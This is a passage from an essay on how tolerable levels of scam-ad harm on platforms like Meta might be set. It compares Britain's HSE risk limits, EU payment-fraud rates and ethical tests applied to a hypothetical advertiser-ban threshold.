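The limit for the public is stricter because others impose the risk on them for society's benefit. HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", when society is willing to live with it for its benefits, confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. Scam ads on Meta would not have met that definition before the leak, because the public could not judge how well Meta was controlling them.

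The test depends mainly on what counts as "reasonably practicable". In 1949, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

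HSE has no formula for less obvious cases, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes rules of thumb. For risks to workers, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to three, meaning that costs may be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor ranges from two when the risk is low to ten when it is high.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the annual risk of death for 1,000 workers, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent one death every ten years on average. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit would be £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the measure only if it cost less than £100,000 a year. If the test multiplied the benefit by three, the employer would have to pay up to £300,000 a year.

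A similar bias would change the result for the invented payments firm that chose between loose and strict screening. If each missed fraud counted three times, loose screening would cost 485,000 and strict screening 320,000, so the firm should choose strict screening. But the comparison with workplace safety is imperfect, because an employer pays for a guard rail, while honest customers would bear much of the burden of strict screening.

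HSE's limits also draw partly on Starr's method. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE first chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk workers in the most dangerous jobs already faced. HSE's limit for major industrial accidents, no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing 50 or more people, has a similar origin in a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. Unlike Starr's accident records, this decision is evidence that accountable people examined a level of risk and approved it.

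HSE can act on a risk even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. The same reasoning would apply to scam ads that do most of their damage to a small group of users.

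### Europe's limits on payment fraud

The EU's limits concern money instead of lives. Online shoppers in the EU normally have to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A payment firm can skip this check if its software finds nothing suspicious about the payment and its overall fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets these maximum rates:

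| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can therefore skip the check on a €200 purchase but not on a €400 one. The rates are based on the value of payments, so 0.13% means 13 cents of fraud in every €100. Under the regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a firm divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. It must count a fraud even if somebody later recovers the money.

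Stricter limits for larger payments make sense because a missed fraud of €500 does more damage than one of €50, while the check is about equally annoying for both. The penalty is also well chosen. A firm that lets too much fraud through has to check its customers more often and loses sales as a result. It can regain the exemption by reducing fraud in whatever way works best.

The rule does little about authorised payment fraud, because a customer who has fallen for a scam will pass the identity check and send the money anyway. But it shows that a public authority can specify a tolerable fraud rate to a hundredth of a percent and attach a consequence to it.

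### Testing a platform's threshold

Choosing the number is harder, and people with the same facts can disagree because they use different ethical tests. For example, a hypothetical platform with 10 million users and 100,000 honest advertisers must decide how certain to be that an advertiser is a scammer before banning it. The average scam costs a user $1,000, and a wrongful ban costs an honest advertiser $5,000.

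| Ban advertisers above | Users scammed per year | Honest advertisers banned | Users' losses | Honest advertisers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20,000 | 100 | $20 million | $0.5 million | $20.5 million |
| 60% | 8,000 | 1,000 | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million |
| 20% | 5,000 | 4,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |

The table leaves out the scammers' gains and the platform's revenue from their ads.

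A test of total costs and benefits favours 60%. Its advantage is that it counts everybody, including the honest advertisers whom an angry public might forget. But the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that when costs and benefits are added up, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. If a high threshold made advertising slightly cheaper for millions of companies, those savings could outweigh the ruin of a few hundred pensioners.

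Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, asks whether any individual could reasonably reject a rule, given how the alternatives would affect other individuals. It does not add up different people's gains and losses. Contractualists disagree about when to judge a rule's effects on individuals. Scanlon's original version judges a rule by how its outcomes would foreseeably turn out for different people (the "ex post" view), as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a rule by each person's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view).

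If we judge the choice beforehand, lowering the threshold from 95% to 60% cuts the average user's expected loss from $2 to 80 cents a year but raises an honest advertiser's from $5 to $50. This test favours 95%, even though total losses are $7.5 million higher at that threshold, because the advertiser has much more at stake than any one user and the test doesn't add together the small losses of ten million users.

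That result changes if some users are much more exposed than others, as they probably are on Meta's platforms. Suppose 1% of users suffer half of the scams. Each of these users has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 at the 95% threshold and a 4% chance at 60%. Lowering the threshold to 60% saves each of them $60 a year on average, which is more than the $45 it costs an honest advertiser. The best threshold is now 60%, because going down to 20% would save each of these users only another $15 and cost each honest advertiser another $150.

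These users may not know they are in the most exposed 1%, although the ad system has in effect identified them from their clicks. It therefore matters whose information is used to estimate the risk. The article *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for using the objective risk instead of the risk estimated from someone's limited information. On that view, a user with a 10% risk has a strong complaint even if every user believes their own risk is 0.2%.

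Judging by outcomes can give a much stricter answer. Suppose the worst scams cost a user $40,000 and the worst wrongful bans cost an advertiser $20,000. A user who lost $40,000 at the 60% threshold, but would have been safe at 20%, has a stronger complaint than any banned advertiser, so the test favours 20%. It would keep favouring lower thresholds as long as each reduction spared somebody such a loss, and the platform might eventually have to stop taking ads from strangers. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends this way of judging but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

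The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed another test in 2003. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving plausibly passes this test because most people impose a small risk on other road users, accept a similar one and benefit from travel.

Scam ads are a less balanced exchange because users bear the losses while the platform earns money from the ads. If the platform is worth $50 a year to each user, the average user still gains overall at the 95% threshold, but the most exposed users don't, because they each lose $100 on average. At the 60% threshold they lose $40, so they gain overall too. Several thresholds can be fair by this test, so it doesn't identify a single best one. The platform could also make the exchange fairer by refunding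 victims.

With these numbers, the 95% threshold fails every test once the most exposed users are counted at their true risk. The tests differ on how far to lower it and on what the platform owes the remaining victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a risk by people's prospects beforehand can't explain why victims should get compensation. Under that test, if the risk was fair when the platform imposed it, the people who were unlucky have no special complaint. Britain's refund rule is easier to justify by looking at outcomes or by asking whether the exchange was fair. The total-cost test supports refunds too, but mainly if they lead companies to prevent more fraud.

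If a wrongful ban cost an honest advertiser $20,000 instead of $5,000, the 95% threshold would produce lower total losses than the 60% threshold, $22 million compared with $28 million. The dispute over Meta's threshold therefore depends heavily on how much wrongful bans cost small businesses. Meta is in the best position to estimate that cost, but it has not published an estimate.

### Should firms or the public decide?

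The best argument for letting firms set the rate is that they know more. Scammers change their methods quickly. A platform can see a new trick in its data and respond the same day, while a regulator might need months to change a rule. A public threshold would also help scammers, who could adjust their ads until they fell just below it.

A regulator might also ban too many honest advertisers. Scam victims attract news coverage and sympathy, while a florist who loses a Facebook account may attract neither. Like a platform that doesn't bear the losses from scams, officials who don't bear the losses from wrongful bans have little reason to avoid them.

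The argument for a public target is that knowing about scams doesn't give a platform a reason to protect other people's money. Meta's staff knew a great deal about scam ads, but its managers limited how much revenue the company could lose by removing them. With a public target, an official who proposed the middle row of the table would have to publicly defend both the 8,000 victims and the 1,000 wrongful bans. Voters, victims and advertisers could then object to a specific number. HSE similarly says that the right limits on industrial risks differ between industries, but that every industry needs to be clear about what the risks are and what limits apply.

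These arguments mostly concern different decisions. Local knowledge is a good reason to let a platform choose its software, thresholds and staffing, but a weak reason to let it choose how much its users should lose. British safety law already makes this distinction. It sets out what employers must achieve and usually lets them decide how, which HSE says gives them room to innovate.

A regulator could combine this approach with Europe's payment rule. Independent inspectors would check a random sample of ad views, and a platform could skip identity checks on advertisers as long as scams made up less than a set share of the sample. Above that share, it would have to verify every advertiser. Meta would have a strong reason to stay below the limit, given what it expected universal verification to cost. Scammers would learn nothing useful, because the threshold for banning an advertiser would remain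 secret.

The regulator would also need to limit wrongful bans. Otherwise the platform could meet the first limit by banning every small advertiser that looked slightly unusual.

### Would a published limit license harm?

One objection is that a company allowed a certain amount of harm will stop reducing harm once it reaches that amount. HSE's answer is that the duty to reduce risk still applies below the limit. In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, less than a twentieth of the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it set them for the activities hardest to control. The low death rate shows that employers don't always let risk rise to a legal limit, but it doesn't show that the limit made work safer.

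Europe's payment rule attaches no such duty to its fraud rates, but it does reward firms for lowering them. A firm that cuts its card fraud from 0.13% to 0.06% can skip checks on larger payments. The rewards come only at set thresholds, so a firm at 0.059% gains no further exemption by falling to 0.02%. It may still have other reasons to reduce fraud, such as having to refund customers. A penalty that rose steadily with the fraud rate would leave fewer gaps in the incentive.

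Keeping the number private doesn't prevent this problem either. Meta had its own targets for revenue from prohibited ads, and nobody outside the company could object that they were too high.

The other objection, that companies will manipulate the measure, is more serious. A payment firm with €800,000 of fraud in €1 billion of card payments has a fraud rate of 0.08%, too high to skip checks on payments above €100. If it adds €400 million of very safe payments, its rate drops to 0.057% and it can skip checks on payments up to €250, although the amount stolen is the same. Meta's revenue targets had the same flaw.

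Even a well-designed numerical limit can be misused. HSE describes its limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense, but *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that people in industry often get them wrong.

Some kinds of manipulation are fairly easy to prevent. A regulator can publish the total number of scams alongside the rate, so that an increase in scams is visible even when the platform grows. It can keep its own definition of a scam, so that a platform can't improve its score by changing its rules. It can also draw its own random sample of the ads people saw, so that Meta's staff couldn't clean up the results in advance, as they did for the Japanese regulators' searches.
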